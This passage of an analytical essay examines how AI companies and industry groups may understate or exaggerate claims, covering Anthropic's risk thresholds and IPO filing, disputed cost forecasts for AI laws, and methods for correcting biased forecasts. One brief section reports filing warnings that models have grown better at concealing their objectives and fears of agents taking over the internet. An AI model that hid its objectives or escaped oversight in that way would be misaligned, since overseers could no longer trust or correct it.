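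When the evidence is unclear, a company can keep its estimate below a threshold by choosing a favourable method. METR's estimate of the acceleration from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A company that wanted an answer below two could have found a defensible method that gave one. If companies published many such estimates, researchers could look for a suspicious cluster just under the limit, but they can't detect one from a single figure of 1.97.

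Companies can also change their risk thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but didn't meet the new threshold, which suggests they may have met the old one. Anthropic changed the wording openly, so this isn't misreporting, but someone who read only that no model had crossed the threshold would get the wrong idea.

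Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that applies if the company observes or expects that AI will double its rate of progress. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

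This counts against the idea that Anthropic will always report being below the line. But by then it had less to lose, because its policy no longer required it to stop training. It also had something to gain, because it was about to sell some 801 million new shares and investors may like to hear that progress is speeding up. Each extra dollar on the share price would bring in about $800 million. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve itself.

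Anthropic may still have understated how much AI was accelerating its research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by mid-July, but the findings Cotra used run to October. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

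### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 is addressed to investors, but regulators, customers and journalists read it too. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", that they had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

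In his September essay, Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6–12 months. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Anthropic's S-1 uses the word "could", which doesn't commit the company to that figure or any other. This helps explain how Mowshowitz could read the same filing as playing down the danger. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice and treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem.

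The form of an S-1 accounts for much of this. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a danger that later materialises, whereas adding one more danger to a long list does the company little harm. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything, usually without saying how likely it is. Listing extinction is especially unlikely to put investors off, because it would make any other shares they might buy worthless too. The part of an S-1 that describes the business is meant to persuade people to buy. Anthropic used its filing to promote AI's benefits, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. Readers can't learn from either part what probability Anthropic's leaders have in mind.

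Investors can learn more from changes between versions of a risk disclosure than from a longer list of possible risks. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

### What would count as proof

As with exaggeration, the best proof of deliberate understatement would be a private record from the same time in which the people behind the public statement rated the danger higher. We would also have to rule out other reasons for the difference, such as protecting a trade secret.

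No AI case described here meets that standard. The August report comes closest, because Anthropic told METR something in private that it didn't tell the public. Its private estimate was just under two, so the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with its best guess but left out its uncertainty. If the estimate had been 2.3, the statement would have misstated Anthropic's belief. The February survey contains a miscount and some leading questions, but carelessness would explain these as well as intent would. The S-1 and Amodei's essays differ in tone and detail, but both are public, so comparing them can't reveal a private belief.

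These cases all involve Anthropic because it showed outsiders more than it had to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave it credit in August for volunteering alarming information, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst. If a company didn't share its internal estimates, METR would have nothing to compare, so a clean record may only mean that outsiders couldn't check.

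## Industry forecasts of what AI regulation will cost

Companies can also resist regulation by forecasting that it will cost too much. They usually know more than officials about what a rule would cost them, but they gain if lawmakers believe a high figure. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to compare forecast costs with actual costs, so the best evidence comes from older environmental and workplace rules.

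### What older rules turned out to cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Their 1999 working paper of the same title covers 25 rules and gives a fuller breakdown. It counts a forecast as about right if the actual figure fell within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error.

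| What regulators forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Forecasts of total cost were less accurate than forecasts of unit cost, partly because regulators expected the rules to achieve more than they did. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If half the plants ignore the rule, the total will be $10 million even though the forecast cost per plant was right, and the public will get half the benefit. For the two main federal agencies in the sample, which regulate pollution and workplace safety, forecasts of unit cost were too high for six rules, too low for six and about right for seven.

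These were government forecasts, and industry's seem to have been worse. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of the subject. One, by Hart Hodges, found that industry's forecasts were too high for all 12 rules he examined, and more than double the later figure for 11 of them. Harrington and colleagues point out that some of his comparisons use a later forecast instead of actual spending, which weakens his evidence. An earlier survey found industry's forecasts of capital spending too high in four cases out of five, and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) in three out of five. A broader government review in 2005 found a more even split for regulators, with 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

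Forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who forecasts that amount is unbiased, but her forecast will be too high four times in five. Simpson tested 18 forecasts by regulators in a way that allows for this and couldn't reject the hypothesis that they were right on average. But they were often far off, ranging from a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost. Simpson worked at the EPA, which had an interest in the answer, and 18 forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate bias. He left industry's forecasts out of the test.

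### Honest reasons for a high forecast

A forecaster can overestimate costs without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by failing to foresee an invention. Nobody could manufacture the coolant HFC-134a commercially in 1986, but by the early 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. This made phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals cheaper than expected. A forecaster may also fail to foresee how people will adapt. Harrington and colleagues mention a forecast that a limit on one contaminant would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers had to destroy only three after the limit took effect.

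Officials also tend to soften a rule before they adopt it. One study found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined, and agencies often make such changes too late to update the forecast. Delay also lowers the eventual cost, because if an industry's protests postpone a rule for two years, engineers have two more years to find a cheaper way to comply. The industry's original forecast may still have been about right for the rule it protested.

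Industry forecasts may still be strategic. When the EPA wrote water pollution rules in the 1970s, the affected industries supplied nearly all the detailed comments on costs, and between drafts the agency loosened the rules and raised its cost estimates. A company may also benefit from a low forecast. DuPont owned patents on several substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, so it had reason to make a ban look affordable. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) found that the 28 more recent studies it examined most often attributed wrong forecasts to poor information about what companies were already doing and too little allowance for new technology.

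### A rule that cost more than forecast

Companies sometimes underestimate their own costs. Section 404 of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act made public companies assess their financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reports that in January 2004 companies expected to spend an average of $1.9 million on the first year. By July they expected $3.1 million, and in March 2005 they reported $4.4 million. These companies were no longer trying to stop the law, so they had less reason to inflate their forecasts. By the fourth year, the average for larger companies had fallen to $1.7 million, according to Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008). The two surveys may not have covered the same companies, but the fall suggests that a forecast that looks far too low after one year can look about right after four.

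Critics still mock the Securities and Exchange Commission for estimating that its rule on internal controls would cost $91,000 per company. Lee explains in *About That $91,000* that the figure covered only the staff time managers' own assessment would take in paperwork. It left out auditors' fees, travel and software, as well as the cost of maintaining the controls, which a 1977 law already required. An opponent who counts all of that and a supporter who counts only the paperwork can differ by millions of dollars without either lying. The same problem arose in Europe's dispute over the cost of AI regulation.

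### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks students' exams or decides who gets a loan. That July, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal.

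Mueller took his main inputs from a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had helped to write for the European Commission. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misused them. The study estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system that did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS thought Mueller had probably multiplied that 17% by the highest estimate of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025.

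If so, he assumed total spending of about €182 billion, since 17% of that is €31 billion. The table keeps the 17% and the €182 billion and changes only the share of spending that the duties apply to.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Where the share comes from | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the €31 billion | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's estimate of "high risk" sectors, by value | €11 billion |
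| 15% | Top of the Commission's range | €4.6 billion |
| 10% | CEPS's assumption | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | Bottom of the Commission's range | €1.5 billion |

So a single assumption accounts for a tenfold difference. Even the 35% is too high, because the proposal covered particular uses of AI within a sector, not the whole sector. Each figure in the table would also halve if companies already did half of what the Act required. Mueller himself said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

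Mueller and Commission staff also disagreed about whether to count quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check and document its work. Mueller said his total included them. Commission staff left them out because most companies making AI already had one, and said including them would be "misleading". CEPS put the cost of setting one up from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The higher setup cost plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. Mueller's think tank gave that figure in its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, as what a smaller company might pay if it deployed a high-risk system. But the requirement to have a quality management system applied to companies that provide high-risk systems, not to those that only use them.

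The Commission's choice to leave out the cost was also convenient. If one provider in five had to set up a quality system, the average cost across all providers would be €39,000 to €66,000, well below €400,000 but above zero.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. CEPS was defending its own study and its client's bill. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) advised readers to check who sits on a think tank's board before believing its reports. Board membership might reveal a motive, but CEPS's arithmetic is much better evidence that the figure was wrong. The arithmetic doesn't show that Mueller knew it was wrong. CEPS called his use of the study "careless", and Tech Monitor reported that he stood by the forecast after the Commission dismissed it as flawed.

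The 17% figure is also flawed. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) notes that the official assessment assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to the value of the AI market. On this assumption, a company that doubles its spending on computing power for the same product would double its compliance costs, even though it wouldn't have to write twice as much documentation.

The Act can't have cost anything close to €31 billion by the end of 2025, because its main obligations weren't due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. But that is mostly because the law took so long to pass and phase in, so it is weak evidence about the cost per system. A better check is a later estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, which put compliance costs at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Mueller's forecast works out at about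 €6.2 billion a year. DIGITALEUROPE also had reason to exaggerate the cost, so bias in the Act's favour is unlikely to explain its lower figure, though the two estimates may not count the same costs.

### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or insure. In *Unintended Costs*, written for the Common Sense Institute, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) gave several forecasts of the law's effects, each based on a different assumption. The institute describes itself as non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise".

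| Assumption | Fewer jobs in Colorado in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 |
| Venture capital investment grows about 40% less | 764 |
| The whole technology sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 |
| Costs rise by 1% in six industries that use AI | About 40,000 |

The 17% and 40% come from research on how venture funding in Europe changed after the EU's data protection law took effect, which is real evidence but about a different law. The jump from 764 jobs to 30,359 comes from applying a fall in the money raised per venture deal to an entire sector that makes up a fifth of the state's economy. Young and colleagues cite no evidence that the law would have affected the whole sector that way.

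They also did not estimate the 1% rise in costs. They called it conservative and said they chose it partly "to demonstrate that even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. But 1% of a hospital's total spending, including surgeons' pay, is not obviously a minimal cost for documenting its software. If the true figure were 0.1%, the loss would presumably be nearer 4,000 jobs. When they instead assumed only that employers would spend 10% more on technology for hiring and managing staff, they estimated a loss of 1,480 jobs.

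The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also warned that such rules would cost Florida $38 billion. According to Young and colleagues, that forecast rests solely on the assumption that productivity would fall by 1%.

The Colorado forecast cannot be tested because the law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but the state has suspended enforcement after a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

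The forecast is still in use. In June an article shared by the Colorado Chamber (2026) repeated that the old law had put 30,000 jobs at risk, without mentioning the lower scenarios. It also cited a report in which the Chamber's foundation said the law's passage had helped set off an exodus of technology companies. Companies can leave because of a law they expect, but to show that this law drove them out, researchers would have to compare Colorado with similar states that didn't pass such a law.

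### California, New York and the case for one federal rule

OpenAI and other opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the AI models that are most expensive to train, predicted in 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so those predictions can't be checked. This biases the evidence, because a forecast is less likely to be tested the more it alarms lawmakers.

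SB 53, the lighter law that California passed the following year, mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco and growing quickly. This is evidence against any claim that a state safety law by itself drives AI companies away. It doesn't refute the forecasts about SB 1047, which would have required more, or show what SB 53 costs.

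New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, so there are no results from it yet. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law modelled on both (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The Trump administration and many technology companies want federal law to override such state laws, which is called pre-emption. They argue that companies can't afford to follow a patchwork of different rules, and Young and colleagues make the same point. The cost of a patchwork depends on how much the rules differ. If ten states ask for the same safety plan, a company can write it once and send it to all of them, but if each asks for a different plan, the company may pay nearly ten times as much. California, New York and Illinois have so far moved towards similar rules, at least for the most advanced models.

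A forecast of what pre-emption would save should also separate the savings from replacing many state rules with one, which removes duplicated work, from the larger savings of replacing them with nothing. The larger savings require giving up whatever protection the state laws provided.

### Forecasts from supporters

Supporters of AI rules have made forecasts that are even harder to check than Mueller's €31 billion figure, which was specific enough for CEPS to rebut. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from a German AI research centre, says that early exposure to the Act gives European companies a "first-mover" advantage in selling trustworthy AI, though it concedes that leading on regulation doesn't guarantee leading the market. The prediction includes no date, market share or comparison with companies elsewhere, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

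Strict rules could plausibly pay for themselves. The economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that tough environmental rules could make companies more competitive, and a 1995 review of eight workplace safety rules suggested that two of them may have saved companies money. But that was only two of the eight, and regulators in the 1999 sample overestimated what their rules would achieve more than twice as often as they underestimated it. A reader who adjusts industry's cost forecasts downward should therefore adjust the promised benefits downward too.

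### What to measure

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, reports that only a few of the studies of EPA rules provide evidence on total cost, even though the agency has been regulating for more than fifty years. Almost no such evidence exists yet for AI rules. Fraas and colleagues recommend deciding at the time a rule is adopted what data to collect, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards what companies were already doing.

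Some of the forecasts' assumptions about the EU Act should be easy to check. Companies have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, so researchers will be able to count them. A survey of all AI systems in use would then give the share that are high-risk, which was the central question in the dispute over the €31 billion figure. The cost per system is harder to measure. Regulators could ask a sample of companies, in confidence, what they spent on testing and documentation before the law applied, what they had budgeted for compliance, and what they spent in the first and fourth years. The budgets would be especially useful, because a company that told lawmakers a rule would cost it €10 million while setting aside €1 million would need to explain the difference.

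## Correcting a forecast for the source's known bias

Lawmakers and investors usually have to act on a forecast long before anyone can check it. If they know how its source tends to err, they can adjust the forecast, which is often better than believing it or ignoring it.

### How far a biased statement should move a listener

Suppose an AI company claims that its system will pass some test within a year whenever it believes this. When it doesn't believe it, it still makes the claim half the time, because the claim attracts investors. Before the company speaks, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that it believes its system will pass within a year. Out of 100 such companies, all 20 that believe it make the claim, and so do 40 of the other 80. Only 20 of the 60 companies making the claim believe it, so hearing the claim raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 33%.

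Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{statement if the company believes it})}{P(\text{statement if it doesn't})}.$$

The fraction is 1/0.5 = 2, which doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. If the company always says "within a year", the fraction is 1 and the statement leaves the odds at 1:4, even when the company is sincere.

The listener presumably cares more about whether systems will pass the test than about what the company believes. Suppose systems pass within a year 60% of the time when the company believes they will, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a pass is 20% before the company speaks and 27% after it says "within a year". If the company says "more than a year", the chance falls to 10%, because a company that believed otherwise would have said so. If the company bluffs 90% of the time, saying "within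 a year" raises the chance by only about one percentage point, while saying "more than a year" still lowers it by ten.

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it, and this holds for sceptics too. Rodney Brooks admitted that Waymo's taxis looked much like the service he had predicted wouldn't exist. His admission is stronger evidence than another sceptic's assurance that the taxis don't count as such a service. But the listener has to know what the speaker's interest is. A company that fears inspection may gain by saying "more than a year", and if so, that forecast deserves less weight too.

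Repetition can also mislead. A listener who started at 20% and doubled the odds each time the company said "within a year" would reach 67% after three interviews. If the company is just repeating itself, the estimate should stay at 33%, where it was after the first interview.

### Estimating the correction from a track record

In practice, nobody tells the listener how often a company bluffs, so the correction has to come from past forecasts. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting a straight line to forecasts and outcomes:

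$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{forecast} + \text{error}.$$

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the forecasts need no correction on average. If b is 1 but a isn't 0, every forecast is off by the same amount. A slope below 1 means the forecaster's high forecasts are too high relative to her low ones, and a slope of 0 means her forecasts contain no information.

For example, suppose a forecaster's record gives a = 0.15 and b = 0.5. When she says 90%, the event happens 60% of the time. When she says 70%, it happens 50% of the time, and when she says 30%, it happens 30% of the time. Subtracting 20 points from all her forecasts would correct the 70% ones but make the 30% ones too low.

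The slope can also exceed 1. The forecaster who wanted to look well informed gave a forecast only half as far from the consensus as her honest estimate. If we measure everything from the consensus, her slope is 2, so a reader should double the distance between her forecast and the consensus.

A short record of missed dates may not show whether a company's bias is a fixed delay (an intercept) or a proportional one (a slope). If a company takes 12 months to deliver on every six-month promise, it may always be six months late, or it may always take twice as long as it says. The first rule corrects a five-year forecast to five and a half years and the second corrects it to ten, so a record of short promises gives little help in correcting a company's date for AGI.

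### From promised months to a range of dates

The following record is invented. A company has made eight forecasts, two of which are still open.

| Promised wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Actual ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 8 | Still waiting after 24 | At least 3.0 |
| 6 | Still waiting after 24 | At least 4.0 |

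The median ratio is 2.0. If we dropped the open forecasts it would be 1.75, which flatters the company. We can't calculate an average, because we don't know how large the last two ratios will become, but we know they belong at the bottom of the table. (If an open forecast had only just passed its deadline, we wouldn't know where to put it. Medical statisticians have methods for this, since some patients in a trial are always still alive when it ends.)

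Eight forecasts are too few to rely on alone, so we should shrink the company's ratio towards the typical ratio for similar companies. The weight on its own record is

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

where n is the number of resolved forecasts, σ is the spread of one company's ratios around its own average, and τ is the spread of those averages across companies. If σ is 0.6 and τ is 0.3, six resolved forecasts get a weight of 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. One would get 0.2 and 36 would get 0.9. If forecasts tend to miss together, as AI forecasts do, n should be smaller than the simple count.

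Suppose similar companies typically take 1.5 times as long as promised. The corrected ratio is then 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8. If the company promises on 1 January 2027 to deliver something in ten months, our central estimate is 18 months, or 1 July 2028.

To get a range, we can reduce the old ratios by the same tenth. Six of the eight were between 1.0 and 2.5, which gives 9 to 22.5 months after the reduction, or October 2027 to mid-November 2028. Judging by the other two, there is about a one in four chance that it will take longer, but we can't tell from the record how much longer. The company's date of 1 November 2027 is inside the range, so correcting the forecast this way doesn't amount to calling the promise false.

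### Forecasts that are biased for a good reason

A forecaster may aim too high or too low because one kind of mistake hurts her more than the other. Suppose an AI company expects to need 100,000 chips next year, give or take 20,000 (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). Each chip it lacks costs it three times as much as each chip that sits idle. It does best by planning for a number that demand has only a one in four chance of exceeding, which is about 113,500. In general, it should choose the forecast that demand will stay below with probability

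$$\frac{\text{cost of one too few}}{\text{cost of one too few} + \text{cost of one too many}}.$$

Over many years, the company's forecasts would be about 13.5% too high on average. That bias is the best policy for the company, but it would mislead investors who read a forecast as the company's central estimate.

A standard regression can't distinguish this company from an incompetent one. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the usual tests of whether a forecaster is rational become unreliable if the forecaster considers one of the two mistakes even slightly worse than the other. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), they asked how much worse one mistake would have to be for a given series of forecasts to be rational. They applied this method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the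 G7 countries, and found that allowing for this difference could significantly change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

In the chip example, an outsider who saw demand exceed the forecast one year in four could infer that the company treats a shortage as three times as bad as a surplus, a plausible ratio. If demand exceeded the forecast one year in 50, the implied ratio would be 49 to 1, and the outsider should look for another explanation, such as a wish to impress investors.

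Warnings of danger can follow the same logic. If a safety group thinks missing a disaster is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, it should warn whenever the probability of disaster exceeds 10%. Its judgement could then be good even if nine in ten of its warnings are false alarms. But a reader who takes each warning to mean that disaster is likely will be badly wrong, so the group should state its probability estimate.

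### Borrowing a record from similar projects

When a forecaster has no useful track record, an analyst can use other forecasters' records instead. In reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the analyst finds a set of similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and decides where in that distribution the new project belongs.

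The British government applies this idea to its own spending plans. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and timescales and lower their estimates of benefits from the start, by percentages based on their own organisation's past errors. Officials without such evidence can use standard figures. For equipment and development projects, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* recommends adding 10–200% to the cost and 10–54% to the duration. At the top of those ranges, a two-year, £100 million project becomes a roughly three-year, £300 million one. Officials reduce the adjustment as they deal with specific risks.

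The right adjustment depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy, compiled data on transport project overruns for the Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, measuring them from the final decision to go ahead.

| Type | Projects | Median overrun | Average overrun | Four in five overran by no more than |
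|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

A railway estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. In one consultancy's analysis, the typical IT project met its budget, but a minority overran by so much that the average overrun was 42%, even though the analysis left out the most extreme 5% at each end. AI forecasts may have a similar pattern, with many of the predicted developments arriving roughly on time and a few taking decades. A single average correction would then be too large for most forecasts and much too small for the rest.

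### Whether the official adjustments worked

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared British projects before and after the Treasury made the method compulsory in 2003. Cost overruns averaged 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects and 5% in 39 transport projects approved after the change. Of the later projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Of 68 American projects planned without the method, 53% stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

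The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The earlier British projects included many kinds of public procurement, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads. The American projects overran by only 8% on average without the method, although their budgets included more contingency. This suggests the 38% came partly from differences in the projects or in how they were measured. Park also left out cancelled projects and any increases during planning.

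The adjustments did little to improve forecasts for individual projects. The later British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A correction for average bias can't remove that spread. A larger budget may also look accurate because managers spend whatever they are given.

Studies disagree about how well reference class forecasting works. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found substantial evidence that the method improves estimates, but also cases where it failed. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement. Research on 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that using the method would have prevented some bad projects and some good ones. The gain in accuracy depends on how closely the past projects resemble the new one.

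Finding similar past projects to compare with is a serious problem for AGI, which has never been built. Researchers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants face the same difficulty, and some suggest using other projects that were equally novel and complex. For AGI, one analyst might choose past AI milestones and another fusion power, and they would get very different dates. An interested party can pick whichever comparison gives the date it wants.

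### Where correction fails

A source may exaggerate more once it expects a discount, like the promoter who submitted $77 million so that the ministry's adjustment would bring it to $100 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this, and recommend that one team make the estimate and another adjust it. Kahneman told Park that reference-class forecasting should also reduce deliberate misstatement if an independent agency does the checking. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of error. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, but Park had no measure of how many planners were lying.

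When a source changes its behaviour, analysts can re-estimate the correction only after enough new forecasts resolve. This takes a few years for construction budgets, but a source making forecasts about 2045 can exaggerate for two decades before analysts can check them against outcomes.

A source's bias can also change direction. AI companies may overstate progress to investors and understate it to regulators, and outsiders who are usually too optimistic about one thing may be too pessimistic about another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts for a test of simple computer tasks. The best score was 24.5% when the survey began, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. A reader who suspected hype and halved the expected gain would have predicted about 42%, but the actual score was 72.6%.

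That error was partly due to AI progress speeding up, which makes old track records misleading. Suppose a company used to take twice as long as it promised to deliver its products. If progress then doubles in speed, the company will deliver on time, and a listener who still doubles its forecasts will expect delivery to take twice as long as it does. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helps, but it leaves less data to learn from.

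### Testing a blanket discount on company leaders

The simplest correction is to double the time an AI company leader says something will take. Doubling six months gives 12, the midpoint of Todd's rule of thumb that "six months" meant six to 18. Four claims from 2024 and 2025 show how well this correction would have worked.

| Claim | Promised date | Date after doubling the wait | What happened |
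|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | September 2025 to March 2026 | By January 2026, leading engineers at two companies said AI wrote all of theirs |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Met on time, by OpenAI's measurements |
| Altman: agents may change companies' output | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Still disputed |
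| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Missed; still open |

Doubling improves Amodei's forecast, on a lenient reading, and makes OpenAI's about a year worse. It is too early to judge the other two, or they are too vague. Four claims are too few to establish a general rule.

The record does count against very large discounts. If things take m times as long as promised, multiplying the promised time by more than 2m − 1 gives a less accurate forecast than taking it literally. For example, if something promised in six months takes 12, m is 2 and the limit is 3. A listener who took "six months" to mean two years would be off by 12 months, while one who took it literally would be off by six.

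No single multiplier can correct every speaker's forecasts on every subject. In December 2015, Musk promised completely autonomous cars, which have already taken 5.5 times as long as he said and still haven't arrived. When correcting his AI forecasts, it is unclear how much weight to give his own record on cars and how much to give other leaders' records on AI.

### What to weigh first

OpenAI's forecast of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 can illustrate a sensible order of steps.

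1. Start with evidence that outsiders can check today, such as independent tests of how long a research task current models can finish. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about the future, and it may support a date without any help from OpenAI's forecast.
2. Then correct the forecast using the company's record on similar claims. OpenAI met its goal for a research intern on time, but one success deserves little weight. With the invented figures used earlier, its ratio would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4. OpenAI restated its goal in September 2026, 18 months ahead, so the corrected wait is about 25 months, which ends in October 2028.
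3. Consider the motive last. A track record already includes the effect of whatever motives the company had when it made its earlier forecasts, so a further discount for the same motive would count it twice. Motive matters more when there is no record, because it suggests which way the error is likely to run, or when the stake has changed. If OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public, a listener would have reason to allow for a later date than its record implies, though one resolved forecast couldn't show how much later.

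## Disclosing conflicts of interest and why it can backfire

A listener can allow for a forecaster's motive only if he knows about it. In the cheap-talk example, the investor could interpret "soon" because he knew that the company wanted to shift his estimate by 18 months. If forecasters disclose their stakes, listeners can discount what they say, and well-informed people with conflicts of interest can go on speaking. But this works only if listeners discount by about the right amount and forecasters don't respond by exaggerating more, and in experiments both conditions often fail.

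### A jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 students to play a guessing game with six jars of coins, worth an average of $18.16 each. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote a suggested value for a listener, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value.

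Listeners always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more the more the listener overestimated the true value. For half of this second group, the listener saw a note in large bold type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
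|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

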